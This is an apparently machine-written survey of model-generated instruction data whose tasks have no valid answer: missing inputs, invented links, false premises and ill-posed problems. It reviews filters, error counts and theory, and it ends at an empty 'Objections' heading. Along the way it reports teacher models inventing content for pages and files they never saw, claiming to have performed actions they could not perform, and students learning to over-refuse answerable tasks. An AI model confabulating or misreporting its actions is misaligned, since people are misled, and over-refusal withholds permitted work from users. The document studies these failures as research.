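# Unanswerable, ill-posed and false-premise tasks in model-generated instruction data

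## How models write training tasks, and how a task can lack a valid answer

Instruction data are pairs of a task and an answer, such as a request to shorten a paragraph and the shortened paragraph. Developers use them to train language models to do what people ask. A model that has only been through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, is poor at this and tends to continue the text of a request instead of carrying it out. Human writers are slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model write the pairs.

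Some tasks that a model writes have no valid answer. They refer to a photograph that nobody attached, ask about today's news, or assume something untrue. The model that writes the responses often answers anyway, and a model trained on such pairs may learn to make things up instead of saying that something is missing.

The training step is supervised fine-tuning: further training of a pretrained model to reproduce the answers in a set of examples. For a task x with a written answer y, made of word pieces y₁ to yₙ, the procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the sum

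−Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives each piece of the written answer a high probability. The sum has no term for whether x has a valid answer. An invented answer pulls on the parameters just as a correct one does.

The teacher is the model that writes the tasks, the answers or both, and the student is the model that trains on them. For example, in Stanford's *Alpaca* project, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the teacher to write 52,000 tasks with answers for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the student, Meta's LLaMA 7B, on them in three hours. In a small blind comparison, the student won 90 times and the teacher 89.

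### From seed tasks to a fine-tuned model

Alpaca simplified an earlier pipeline, which Wang, Kordi and colleagues described in *SELF-INSTRUCT* (2022). There GPT-3 was both teacher and student. The steps ran as follows:

1. The authors and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each an instruction with one worked example.
2. To get new instructions, they put eight existing ones in a numbered list under the words "Come up with a series of tasks" and let GPT-3 continue from number nine. Six of the eight came from the seeds and two from GPT-3's earlier output.
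3. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for each new instruction, with worked examples from other tasks as a pattern. For most tasks it wrote the input first. For classification tasks it wrote the label first and then an input to match, because the other order gave lopsided data: for a task about spotting grammar errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical sentences.
4. Simple rules threw out near-duplicates, answers that merely repeated the input, and instructions with words such as "image", "picture" or "graph". The last of these rules is a keyword filter.
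5. The authors fine-tuned GPT-3 on what remained, about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 pairs of input and answer.

Apart from the keyword filter, nothing in this sequence tests whether a task has a valid answer.

### Where the defects enter

Missing attachments begin in the second step, where the prompt gives GPT-3 example instructions without their inputs. Many of these instructions refer to material they don't contain, such as the seeds "Select the oldest person from the list" and "Return the SSN number for the person". A complete example has a separate field for the list, but the prompt for new instructions leaves that field out, so GPT-3 sees and copies requests without the material they refer to.

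The third step should fill the gap, but its prompt also lets the model go straight to the answer when a task needs no input. An essay about school safety, for example, needs no attachment, so an empty input field does not prove that a task is faulty. But GPT-3 sometimes skipped the input when the task needed one. One invalid example from Wang and colleagues is the instruction "Find out what the author's attitude towards working part-time is", with no author and no text. In the answer field, GPT-3 wrote a paragraph praising part-time work and then concluded that the author seemed positive about it. The reviewer marked the input as invalid and the answer as correct. Training on this pair gives a student model practice in inventing the missing document and then reporting on it.

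Invented links arise in a similar way. A request to summarise a web article needs a URL, and a teacher model without web access can only generate a string that looks like one. The paired answer then describes a page that the teacher never opened and that may not exist.

Rewriting tasks to make them harder can introduce contradictions. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced one such method, Evol-Instruct, in which ChatGPT rewrote Alpaca's 52,000 tasks over four rounds, ending with 250,000. In each round, ChatGPT received one of six prompts at random, including one to add another constraint or requirement in 10 to 20 words. Suppose a task states that Ana is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carl, then asks who is the youngest. Adding "Carl is three years older than Ana" makes the task longer and seemingly harder, but leaves it with no answer. The prompt requires the result to be reasonable, but the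 model adds the condition before anyone has tried to solve the new version.

*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) still uses this method, with a closely related prompt for school mathematics problems and GPT-4o as a teacher. The prompt contains instructions to change the quantities and durations in a problem and to add one to three operations. These changes can easily make a problem impossible, for example by having a shop sell more apples than it had.

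Filtering can also make things worse. After ChatGPT rewrote a task and answered the new version, *WizardLM* discarded the task if the answer contained "sorry" and was under 80 words, taking this as a sign that the model had difficulty with it. This removes some impossible tasks, but only those ChatGPT identified as impossible, and it removes the honest replies along with them. Impossible tasks that ChatGPT answered confidently pass the filter.

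Developers recognized part of the problem early. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, the software developer Simon Willison reprinted the prompt that Alpaca's makers used to generate new tasks. It requires that a language model be able to complete the tasks, and rules out pictures, sound and actions such as waking somebody at 5pm. Newer pipelines put more of their effort into checking. *Self-Foveate* (2025), which has a teacher model write instructions from a source text, notes that the text may not answer all of them, and has the teacher replace the failures over several rounds. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns user-written queries into templates, matches them to suitable documents, and has a judge model filter the resulting pairs for quality. Tying each task to a document helps prevent missing inputs, since the document is there from the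 start.

### The kinds of unanswerable task

In the general sense, a task is unanswerable if the model cannot correctly complete it as asked with what it has. The reasons vary considerably.

An infeasible task needs an ability or access that the model lacks. *Defining Boundaries* (Zhang, Xu and Cai, 2024) gives the example "Change my car tire on the side of the road." A request for current information, such as the latest audience score of a television series, also needs access, but the failure is harder to notice because the model may have an old answer that was once right. A missing-input task refers to a text, file, figure or fact that nobody supplied. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. A false-premise task assumes something untrue, for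 example by asking when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.

An ill-posed problem has conditions that contradict each other, like the one about Ana and Carl, or that fail to fix an answer. For the second sort Kirichenko and colleagues have a good specimen. A man travels 400 km by train and the rest of the way by car in 6.5 hours; with 200 km by train and the rest by car he needs 7 hours. How fast are the train and the car? Write T and C for the speeds and D for the whole distance:

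400/T + (D − 400)/C = 6.5

200/T + (D − 200)/C = 7

The problem gives two equations for three unknowns. If the journey is 600 km long, the train travels at 100 km/h and the car at 80. If it is 1,000 km, the train travels at 200 km/h and the car at about 133. Nothing in the text favors either answer, though the problem reads like an ordinary textbook exercise.

Researchers have sorted such tasks in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues sort by the ability that is lacking, and have four categories: physical interaction, virtual interaction, non-text input or output, and self-awareness. AbstentionBench is a collection of 20 datasets for testing whether models decline when they should, and its makers sorted the questions they found there by what is wrong with them. Their six scenarios are:

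- Answer Unknown: there is no documented, agreed answer, and more detail would not help.
- False Premise: the question rests on an untrue statement.
- Stale: the question concerns events after the model's pretraining.
- Subjective: the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- Underspecified Context: the background to the question lacks a key detail.
- Underspecified Intent: the question itself leaves open what the user means, as when someone asks when "we" last missed a basketball tournament.

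| Task | Kind | Zhang and colleagues | AbstentionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a car tire | Infeasible | Physical interaction | No clear match |
| Translate an audio file | Infeasible | Non-text input or output | Answer Unknown |
| Give the latest audience score | Current information | Virtual interaction | Stale |
| Work out a dose without the weight | Missing input | No match | Underspecified Context |
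| Find the speeds of train and car | Ill-posed | No match | Underspecified Context |
| Date Orwell's *Tom Sawyer* | False premise | No match | False Premise |
| Tell of a time you surprised others | Asks for a human life | Self-awareness | Subjective |

The two schemes overlap less than the names suggest. Both cover current information, requests that treat the model as a person, and requests for media that it cannot handle. Zhang and colleagues call their four categories exhaustive for infeasible tasks, which may be fair, but the list has no place for the dog and Orwell examples, where the fault lies in the request. AbstentionBench has the opposite weakness. It oddly puts the audio file under Answer Unknown, since a system with the file and a way to process sound could translate the recording. Contradictory conditions also fit none of its six definitions well. Kirichenko and colleagues say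 that their scenarios are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

### Infeasible for which system?

The train problem has no single answer for any reader, but whether a task is infeasible also depends on the system attempting it. "Open this link and summarise the page" is infeasible for a text-only model but feasible for one with a browser. Zhang and colleagues therefore restrict their categories to text models without external tools.

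The set of tasks a model can carry out changes quickly. In March 2024 Anthropic added a sentence to Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, to stop the model from behaving as if it could open links. Willison quotes it from Anthropic's Alex Albert: Claude "cannot open URLs, links, or videos", and should explain this and ask the user to paste in the material. In September 2025, according to its *Release Notes*, Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude retrieve web pages and PDF documents. By April 2026 Willison listed both web search and web fetching among Claude's tools in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. Even then, Claude's ability to look things up online varied between conversations, since Anthropic's *System prompts* page distinguishes chats with web search turned off from others.

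A sentence in a system prompt is easy to delete, but a refusal that a student model has learned through fine-tuning stays in its parameters when somebody connects a browser. This is a drawback of canned refusals. In the training data of Zhang and colleagues, the reply to an infeasible task is picked at random from a list of stock phrases such as "I can't perform that action" and "This seems a bit outside my scope". None of them mentions the missing ability, so nothing connects the reply to the reason for refusing. A student that learned to answer every request containing a link with such a phrase could keep refusing after it got a browser. This would be over-refusal, which means abstaining on a task that it could have answered.

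One remedy is to state in the example which tools the model has. In their tests, Kirichenko and colleagues used a system prompt to tell models that no tools were enabled and that they could not run code or reach the internet. With that prompt, "I can't open the link here" is a correct response. A training set could pair such examples with others in which the model has a browser and should use it.

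Tools make only some seemingly infeasible tasks feasible. A model with a browser can open a real link, but if the teacher model invented the link, the task is still missing its input. A search engine also cannot supply a private detail that the task omits, such as the weight of a particular dog.

### Wrong answers and harmful requests

An unanswerable task is easy to confuse with an answerable one that is paired with a wrong answer. Taori and colleagues report that Alpaca named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The question is valid, and changing the answer to Dodoma produces a good training example. *Mimir* (2026), a small language model whose languages include Danish, relies in part on this kind of repair. Its developers correct flawed answers in existing datasets instead of discarding them. The flaws they mention are wrong facts, irrelevance and bad formatting, which are all faults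 in the answer.

For the essay on part-time work, no better content exists. GPT-3's answer is a confabulation, a confident answer whose content the model invented, and a more fluent or better-informed version would be one too. The honest reply is an abstention, which says that the task cannot be done as asked, names what is missing or false, or asks for the missing information. A checker who compares answers with an encyclopedia will catch the error "Dar es Salaam" but will have nothing to compare a made-up author with.

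Harmful requests are a separate category because they can have valid answers. A model may know well how to pick the lock on a front door, but its developers want it to withhold the instructions. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, separates three grounds for declining and gives each a score: a(x) for whether the query x has an answer, c(x, y) for the model's confidence in a response y, and h for agreement with human values. A system abstains fully if any one of the scores is zero. Because a(x) depends only on the query, it fits the Orwell and *Tom Sawyer* examples but not the link example, where answerability also depends on the system's tools. The survey discusses the model's capabilities under the second ground, confidence.

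The three grounds may be less separate inside a model. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) wrote pairs of queries that differ only in whether there is a reason to abstain, such as a question about the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and the same question about a novel that does not exist. For each of three reasons (an ambiguous query, a fictional entity, a harmful request), they computed the average difference in the model's internal activations across 64 pairs. Adding that difference to the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made it abstain more, and subtracting it made it abstain less. The difference computed for one reason also shifted abstention for the others, so the three seem to share a component. If that holds more widely, training a student to refuse dangerous requests could also change how it treats a missing attachment,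 and vice versa. However, the experiments used models of three and four billion parameters, and none of the queries involved a missing file or an absent tool.

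## Inspection of the datasets: which unanswerable tasks appear and how often

Several research teams have read samples of model-written tasks and counted the faulty ones. Wang and colleagues checked the *SELF-INSTRUCT* data after a keyword filter had removed instructions with words such as "image" and "graph". One author read 200 randomly chosen instructions, each with one input and one answer. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the answer was acceptable in 58%. All three parts passed in 54%.

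The figure for inputs comes closest to a count of missing-input tasks. Forty-two examples had an unsuitable input, but some of those inputs may have been present and of the wrong kind, so 21% is more of an upper limit than an estimate. With only 200 examples, chance could also move the figure by about six points either way. The gap between 58% and 54% represents eight examples in which a faulty task has an acceptable answer, as with the essay on part-time work, so a reviewer who graded only the answers would have passed them.

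A second manual count gave a similar result. Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Instructions*, had OpenAI's text-davinci-002 write about 68,000 examples from 15 seed examples, then read 200 of the new ones. They judged 113 correct. In 35 (17.5%) the input did not match the task, in 9 the instruction made no sense, and in 43 the answer was wrong. The input for one of the mismatched tasks should include a list of countries and their capitals, but it contains only a clue, that the capital city is on two continents. The model answered "Istanbul, Turkey". Honovich and colleagues counted the example as incorrect because the list is missing, but defended the answer as a match for the clue. It doesn't quite match, because the capital of Turkey is Ankara, an error they apparently missed.

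### The rules for Alpaca

Alpaca's makers tried twice to keep out impossible tasks, first in the prompt and then in the code. The prompt that Willison reprinted rules out pictures, sound and actions such as reminders, and it also sets rules for the input field. The field should contain a specific example with realistic data and no simple placeholders, ideally in no more than 100 words, and can be left empty if the task needs no input. Three complete examples follow, with their inputs. In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, GPT-3 saw only instructions without inputs at this stage, so Alpaca's prompt should have led to fewer missing inputs.

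None of the rules covers web pages. The length limit may even have made links more common, because few news articles fit into 100 words, while a link is short and specific and looks like real data.

Alpaca's script, published under the GitHub account tatsu-lab, then discards every task whose instruction contains one of 18 terms: "image", "graph", "picture", "file", "map" and their plurals, plus "draw", "plot", "go to", "video", "audio", "music", "flowchart" and "diagram". The script matches whole words, ignores capitalization, and checks only the instruction, not the input.

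The table applies this rule to six tasks. The first two come from the *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned*, which accompanies a version of the data that open-source contributors corrected. The third comes from *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2024), a study of errors in instruction data. The last three are hypothetical.

| Instruction | Input | Listed word | Result | Can a text-only model do it? |
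|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the given article in 200 words | A BBC link | None | Kept | No |
| Classify the following shape | The note "Picture Attached" | None | Kept | No |
| Create a flow chart of how a web browser works | Empty | None | Kept | Only as text |
| Summarize the plot of *Hamlet* | Empty | "plot" | Discarded | Yes |
| Explain how to file a tax return | Empty | "file" | Discarded | Yes |
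| Map each country to its capital | France, Japan | "map" | Discarded | Yes |

The BBC link gets through because it is in the input field, and the flow chart because the list has "flowchart" as one word. "Videos" and "diagrams" would also get through, since the list has only their singular forms. Developers can close such gaps. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) is a text-only reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and its developers removed every training query that referred to an image or contained a URL, the latter because they thought it might lead to hallucinations. The URL rule also removes some answerable tasks, such as extracting the domain name from a web address, which needs no browser.

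A missing input is harder to catch because there is no keyword to search for. "Find the average of these numbers" is a good task if the numbers are in the input field and a faulty one if they are not. Empty input fields are too common to be a useful sign, since about 44% of the *SELF-INSTRUCT* examples and 60% of the Alpaca examples have one. A checker has to read the instruction and the input together. *AM-Thinking-v1* used a language model for this in its mathematics data and removed the queries flagged as unclear or incomplete.

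How many good tasks Alpaca lost to its word list is unknown, because the script drops them without keeping a count.

### What got through

The *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned* lists hallucinated answers first among Alpaca's faults. Many instructions referred to data on the internet, which "just caused GPT3 to hallucinate an answer". For the BBC link, the teacher wrote a paragraph about protests in Belarus against Alexander Lukashenko, including police violence and European sanctions, though it could not open the page. Another link pointed to a domain reserved for examples in documentation, which could not have hosted a news article, but the teacher still supplied a headline about a NASA mission to look for signs of ancient life on Mars. It also classified the shape in the nonexistent picture as a triangle.

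Some tasks are requests for an action, such as "Increase the font size to 12 points" with no document supplied. The teacher replied to this one as if it had made the change.

Four more examples appear among the first 40 entries of the released data. One instruction is to transcribe a recording, but its input is only the phrase "Recording about the history of Waterloo", and the answer is a short history of the battle. Another is to describe a difficult decision, and the answer is a first-person story by a project manager at a construction company. A third asks which lines of longitude divide North and South America. This is a false-premise task, since no line of longitude separates the two continents. The teacher answered without correcting the premise and named the Panama Canal. It abstained on the fourth, "Render a 3D model of a house", and wrote that a GPT model cannot fulfill this type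 of instruction. Forty neighboring entries are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that such tasks are not rare.

The teacher abstained inconsistently. It returned only the placeholder "No Output" when asked for a logo to represent the word "courage", but it described a suitable design in words when asked for a logo for a recycling website. Such a description is probably the most useful reply a text model can give. A student model trained on Alpaca therefore sees inconsistent answers to very similar requests.

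Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected further cases, whose invented answers vary in accuracy. One task is to summarize an article, but the input is a link to Wikipedia's page on artificial intelligence. The teacher could write a sound definition of the subject from memory, so its answer may well resemble the real page. Another task is to write a tweet about an article on an animal rescue in Thailand, but the input field contains only the words "The article". The teacher wrote that rescuers had freed 63 bears from traffickers. A third task mentions a dataset of 500 people with the variable "income" but includes no data, and the answer gives a mean income of $50,000. Weber-Genzel and colleagues class tasks with missing information as errors because they think a model should ask the user for the input instead of making it up.

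They also counted such cases. They took 300 Alpaca examples that do not occur in the cleaned version and paired each with the most similar example from that version. Three of the authors then judged, without knowing which was which, whether one of the two was clearly worse. An example counted as faulty only if all three agreed after discussion. This left 146 faulty examples:

- 77 contained noise, such as a stray marker for an empty input.
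- 29 needed images, tables or web access.
- 14 had factual or arithmetical errors, a category that also includes answers that go out of date.
- 13 did not give enough information to complete the task.
- 13 had some other fault in the answer.

The second and fourth groups together make up 42 examples, or 29% of the faulty ones. The 300 examples came from the part of the data that the cleaners had changed or removed, so this rate does not apply to Alpaca as a whole. The annotators also had to be lenient and call a pair equal when in doubt, so they may have let some unanswerable tasks pass.

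Reading by hand is slow, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether the training process itself could point to the faulty examples. For each example they recorded the probability p that a student model gave to each of the L word pieces of the answer, in each of E passes through the data, and computed the score

−(1/E) Σₑ (1/L) Σₗ p(e, l).

A high score means that the student still predicted the answer poorly after seeing it several times. This should pick out inventions such as the 63 bears, since nothing in the task leads to that number. Success was measured by average precision, which is 100% if every faulty example ranks above every sound one. The score reached 72% on the underspecified tasks, against 48% for a random order, but only 62% against 51% on tasks that needed images, tables or the web. These results are tentative because they rest on 13 and 29 examples, but a developer could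 use such a ranking to decide what to read first. It would be less help with an answer like the definition of artificial intelligence, which is easy to predict even though the teacher never opened the page.

### Rates and how researchers measured them

Zhang and colleagues searched a larger set of 12,784 training tasks from the cleaned version of Alpaca for infeasible tasks to use in a training experiment with refusals. They judged about 7.5% (roughly 960) infeasible, even though contributors had already tried to remove such cases.

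The figure needs some caution because Zhang and colleagues name neither the model that judged the tasks nor the cut-off for calling a task infeasible. A small error rate also matters a lot when most tasks are feasible. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of feasible tasks, the figure would be 5% even for a dataset with no infeasible ones. The count also depends on their four categories. These include requests for personal experience, such as the one about a difficult decision, which many people would accept as a prompt for fiction, but they might not cover the tweet about the Thai article.

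Newer projects often screen tasks before training, and some publish the rejection rates. Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-360°*, built a dataset for agents that operate Word, Excel and PowerPoint. They started from real questions in search logs, forums and help pages, and had a language model rewrite each one as a concrete task for one of 66 prepared templates, such as a document with text or a spreadsheet with figures. A language model then judged 79,075 candidate tasks and rejected 24.7% of them, which left 59,553. The reasons varied, as these shares of all candidates show:

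| Reason for rejection | Word | Excel | PowerPoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs another application | 15.6% | 13.3% | 12.1% |
| Refers to an object that the document lacks | 2.9% | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| Describes no concrete action | 1.6% | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Concerns the version of the software | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Irrelevant or otherwise invalid | 2.7% | 7.0% | 1.5% |

About half to two-thirds of the rejected tasks needed another application. Many of these are infeasible only because of the limits that Mu and colleagues set, since printing a document or moving a table from Excel to Word is routine on an ordinary computer. The second row comes closest to a rate of missing inputs, covering tasks such as formatting a chart in a document that has no chart. PowerPoint has the highest rate in that row. It had only 6 templates, against 30 each for Word and Excel, so a suitable match was probably harder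 to find.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, generated competition programming problems with OpenAI's o3-mini and had GPT-5 attempt them. They dropped about 36.9% of the problems because GPT-5's programs failed every test, which they took as a sign that a problem was ambiguous or underspecified. The real share of ill-posed problems could be a good deal lower. Some problems may have been too hard for GPT-5, and others may have had faulty tests, because the expected results came from a majority vote among programs that other models had written.

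After this step, GPT-5, the strongest solver that Wu and colleagues compared, passed all tests on 67% of the remaining problems and passed some tests but fewer than 20% on 3.07%. But people who checked 150 problems from the fine-tuning data found that 10% were not well defined. A solver can pass the tests for an ill-defined problem if it makes the same guess as the models whose votes set the expected results, and it can fail a well-defined one. Failure by a strong solver is therefore a rough proxy for ill-defined problems. The human check gives a better estimate for the data that student models trained on, though it rests on only 15 faulty problems.

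Dataset makers can also be unsure which tasks are answerable. *When2Call* (2025) presents a dataset about when a model should use a tool and when it should say that it cannot answer. The paper reports a manual check of 100 model-written questions, which found 82% acceptable. The other 18% is not a rate of accidentally unanswerable tasks, because the check covered every kind of flaw and the dataset includes unanswerable questions on purpose. But one of the reported flaws is relevant to all the other counts. Some questions that supposedly required a tool also allowed a vague, partial answer without one. The paper says that admitting inability was probably still the better reply, but acknowledges that this judgment is more subjective.

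Missing attachments also occur in human-written data. *MedRedFlag* (2026) started with 50,991 exchanges between patients and physicians on Reddit and removed 10,771 of them (21%) for references to images, even though posts with pictures and links had already been removed from the source dataset. The new search was deliberately cautious and also covered the physicians' replies, so some of the removed questions may have been answerable without the image. Unlike in Alpaca, where there was never a photo and the teacher's answer has no basis, a patient who mentions a photo has usually posted one, and the physician can look at it before replying. The example becomes faulty when the photo is later removed, but the original reply may still be correct.

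The rates therefore measure different things, and averaging them would be meaningless. Together they suggest that unanswerable tasks are more than a few isolated cases, at least in data that nobody has screened carefully.

The frequency of faulty examples is a poor guide to what a student model learns from them. In a small trial, Weber-Genzel and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of T5, a model with three billion parameters. They trained one on data in which about 8% of the examples were faulty, and the other on the same data with those examples corrected. The two models scored almost the same for overlap with reference answers, at 35.7% and 35.9%. But when they gave T0, an existing model, a type of prompt that had always had a blank answer in its training data, it gave a blank answer every time. Most of the faults in these trials were wrong or blank answers to valid tasks, so the effect of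 invented answers to unanswerable tasks needs separate experiments.

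## Theory: why training on invented answers could teach a model to invent

Since the fine-tuning loss doesn't depend on whether an answer had any basis, training on Alpaca teaches a student to reply to the BBC link with the teacher's paragraph about Belarus. Memorizing that paragraph does little harm, because the student will probably never see the link again. The concern is that the student may also learn to invent content for other links.

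### The simplest case

Suppose the training data contain one recognizable kind of unanswerable task, such as summarizing a link. The teacher abstained on *a* of these tasks and invented an answer to *b* of them. Let *q* be the probability that the student abstains on a task of this kind. The probability of any particular reply is then a product: the chance of that course (*q* for abstaining, 1 − *q* for answering) times the chance of that exact wording, given the course. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the part of the loss that depends on *q* can stand alone:

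L(q) = −[a log q + b log(1 − q)]

Its slope is −a/q + b/(1 − q), which is zero when a(1 − q) = bq, or

q = a/(a + b).

The slope increases with *q*, so this point is the minimum. The student's loss is lowest when it abstains exactly as often as the teacher did. If the teacher never abstained, only −*b* log(1 − *q*) remains, which is lowest at *q* = 0.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general version. When a student has no useful knowledge about a group of training questions, it can still reduce its loss with a "blind guess", a single distribution of answers that fits the whole group as well as possible. In supervised fine-tuning, that distribution is the mix of answers in the group. Kang and colleagues propose that the student falls back on this distribution when it is later given unfamiliar questions,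 and their experiments support this.

The next table uses a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 tasks. Of these, 750 are infeasible, and the teacher answered all of them. That share matches the 7.5% that Zhang and colleagues estimated for cleaned Alpaca data.

| What the developer does | Best *q* on infeasible tasks if the student can recognize them | Best *q* on every task if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
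| Leaves the 750 invented answers | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrites all 750 as abstentions | 1 | 750/10,000 = 0.075 |
| Leaves them and adds 750 new infeasible tasks with abstentions | 0.5 | 750/10,750 ≈ 0.07 |
| Deletes the 750 tasks | Any value | 0 |

Adding abstentions is weaker than rewriting the invented answers, because the invented answers stay in the data. Adding 2,250 abstentions would bring *q* to 0.75, but no number of them would bring it to 1. Deleting the invented answers makes both *a* and *b* zero, so the loss is the same for every *q* and the data do not determine what the student should do.

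These values are probabilities, and a system that always picks the most likely next word will not reproduce them exactly. Such a system could refuse even when *q* is below 0.5, because stock refusals concentrate their probability on a few phrases, while invented answers spread theirs over many different openings.

### When the student cannot tell the tasks apart

In the last column of the table, the student can't recognize an infeasible task, so all 10,000 tasks form one group. Rewriting the 750 answers then gives every task an abstention probability of 7.5%. The student would wrongly refuse about 694 of the 9,250 answerable training tasks and would refuse only about 56 of the 750 infeasible ones.

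Real students probably fall somewhere in between, relying on cues that are only partly right. Suppose 1,500 of the tasks mention "the article", but only half include it. If the 750 without it are the infeasible ones and now have refusals, a student that responds to the phrase, regardless of whether the text is present, will have q = 0.5 on all 1,500. It will refuse half of the requests that include the article.

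Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, describe this problem in training sets for factual questions. In the usual method, a developer has a model answer every question, keeps the reference answers where it was right, and substitutes "I don't know" where it was wrong. Many questions with opposite labels are close together in the model's internal representation, which they call a static conflict. They report that accuracy after such training fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions. They attribute the drops to over-refusal.

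They also identify a dynamic conflict: fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer, so some "I don't know" labels become wrong during training. This should matter less for missing inputs, since fine-tuning can't supply an article that was left out of the prompt. Missing inputs may also be easier to recognize than gaps in knowledge, because the evidence is in the prompt. But the refusal labels have to be on the right tasks. When Kang and colleagues assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the student's refusals no longer tracked how unfamiliar a question was.

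### Imitating a teacher who knows more

Even correct answers can teach a model to invent if it hasn't already learned the facts in them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued this in a 2023 talk at UC Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*. The technology news site The Decoder reported his example, a training question that asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. The correct answer is *Solo*, but if the film was missing from the model's pretraining data, the example trains the model to produce a title without having learned the right one. Schulman expected the same from Alpaca's method, which trains a small model on the answers of a larger one with more knowledge.

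The post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, from the time of GPT-3, puts the argument in terms of probability. Let *h* be information that the teacher has and the student lacks. The best the student can do at imitating the teacher's answer *y* to a task *x* is

p(y | x) = Σₕ p(h | x) p(y | x, h).

Sampling an answer from this distribution is equivalent to guessing *h* and then writing as if the guess had been observed. The student learns to answer as confidently as the teacher without having the teacher's information.

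When a physician's reply in *MedRedFlag* correctly describes a rash, a student model without the patient's photo has to guess what the rash looked like to imitate the reply. In the BBC link example, the guess is already in the training data for the student to copy.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) restates Schulman's argument as two possible outcomes of training a student on an answer it does not know. The student can memorize that one pair, which is harmless but of little use, or it can generalize and learn to make things up. Readers objected in the comments that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters might teach it the fact. That is a fair point about Han Solo, but it doesn't apply to an invented link, because there is no fact to learn.

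Imitation can also produce over-refusal. Goldberg notes that a student trained on another model's answers may learn to abstain on questions that it could answer but the teacher could not. Schulman's remedy was to include demonstrations that express doubt or challenge a premise, and then to use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers, to teach the model when to respond in these ways.

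### What learning unknown facts does to known ones

Schulman's account concerns the student's readiness to answer. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested it against two other explanations: that new facts use up limited storage, and that they interfere with similar facts the model has already stored. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

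In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it did not. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then dropped by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown ones. Training on only known facts caused no such drop.

To find the reason, Kaplan and colleagues made up places and assigned each to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a splice of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while the identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. If practicing answers to unknown questions were enough to cause the damage, both sets should have been equally harmful. In a test with 10,000 facts and four degrees of resemblance to real names, the losses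 rose with resemblance, from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

Their explanation treats the model's knowledge as an associative memory. Each subject has a vector *k*, each answer has a vector *u*, and the memory links the two. One training step on a new subject *j* with answer *a* changes the score of answer *y* for some other subject *h* by

η · [uᵧ · (uₐ − ū)] · [kⱼ · kₕ],

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two subjects overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece too, because the model represents the two names similarly. The formula predicts which facts will suffer most but not by exactly how much.

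This is good evidence about forgetting, but it leaves the question of abstention open. A student could keep every fact it had and still describe web pages it never opened. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, and its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak. Penalizing drift from an earlier snapshot of the model reduced the drop to 1.7 points. They did not separate Alpaca's inventions from its true but unfamiliar facts. If the interference account is right, realistic inventions, such as the 63 bears rescued in Thailand, could damage related knowledge more than absurd ones.

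### Inputs that the training data never contain

Deleting every unanswerable task leaves *q* undetermined. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for models that answer questions about images. The training loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each example's answer, given the question and its matching image. If every example comes with the right image, no term in the average involves a blank or mismatched one, so the loss is the same whatever the model does with such inputs.

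To explain why models answer anyway, Ahmed and colleagues add the assumption that the model averages over the images that usually accompany such a question. This is the same sum over guesses as in the imitation argument, with the missing image as *h*. The assumption is plausible, but they do not derive it. The proposition also assumes that the reply to each input can be adjusted separately. In a real network, the same parameters produce all the replies, so training on thousands of answered questions will probably make the model more likely to answer when the image is blank too.

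Another of their propositions is that ignoring the image increases a model's loss by the mutual information between answer and image given the question, which is how much the image adds to what the question already reveals about the answer. The image can add little. In their ten subject areas, at least one of five commercial models answered 46% of the questions correctly without seeing the image. Text tasks have the same weakness, because a student can reproduce a definition of artificial intelligence without reading the Wikipedia page that the task links to.

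Ahmed and colleagues built a training method on "support completion", which means adding the missing kinds of input to the training data with abstentions as the answers. In the notation of the simplest case, this raises *a* above zero. Alpaca has a different problem, since its invented answers already put *b* above zero.

### Objections

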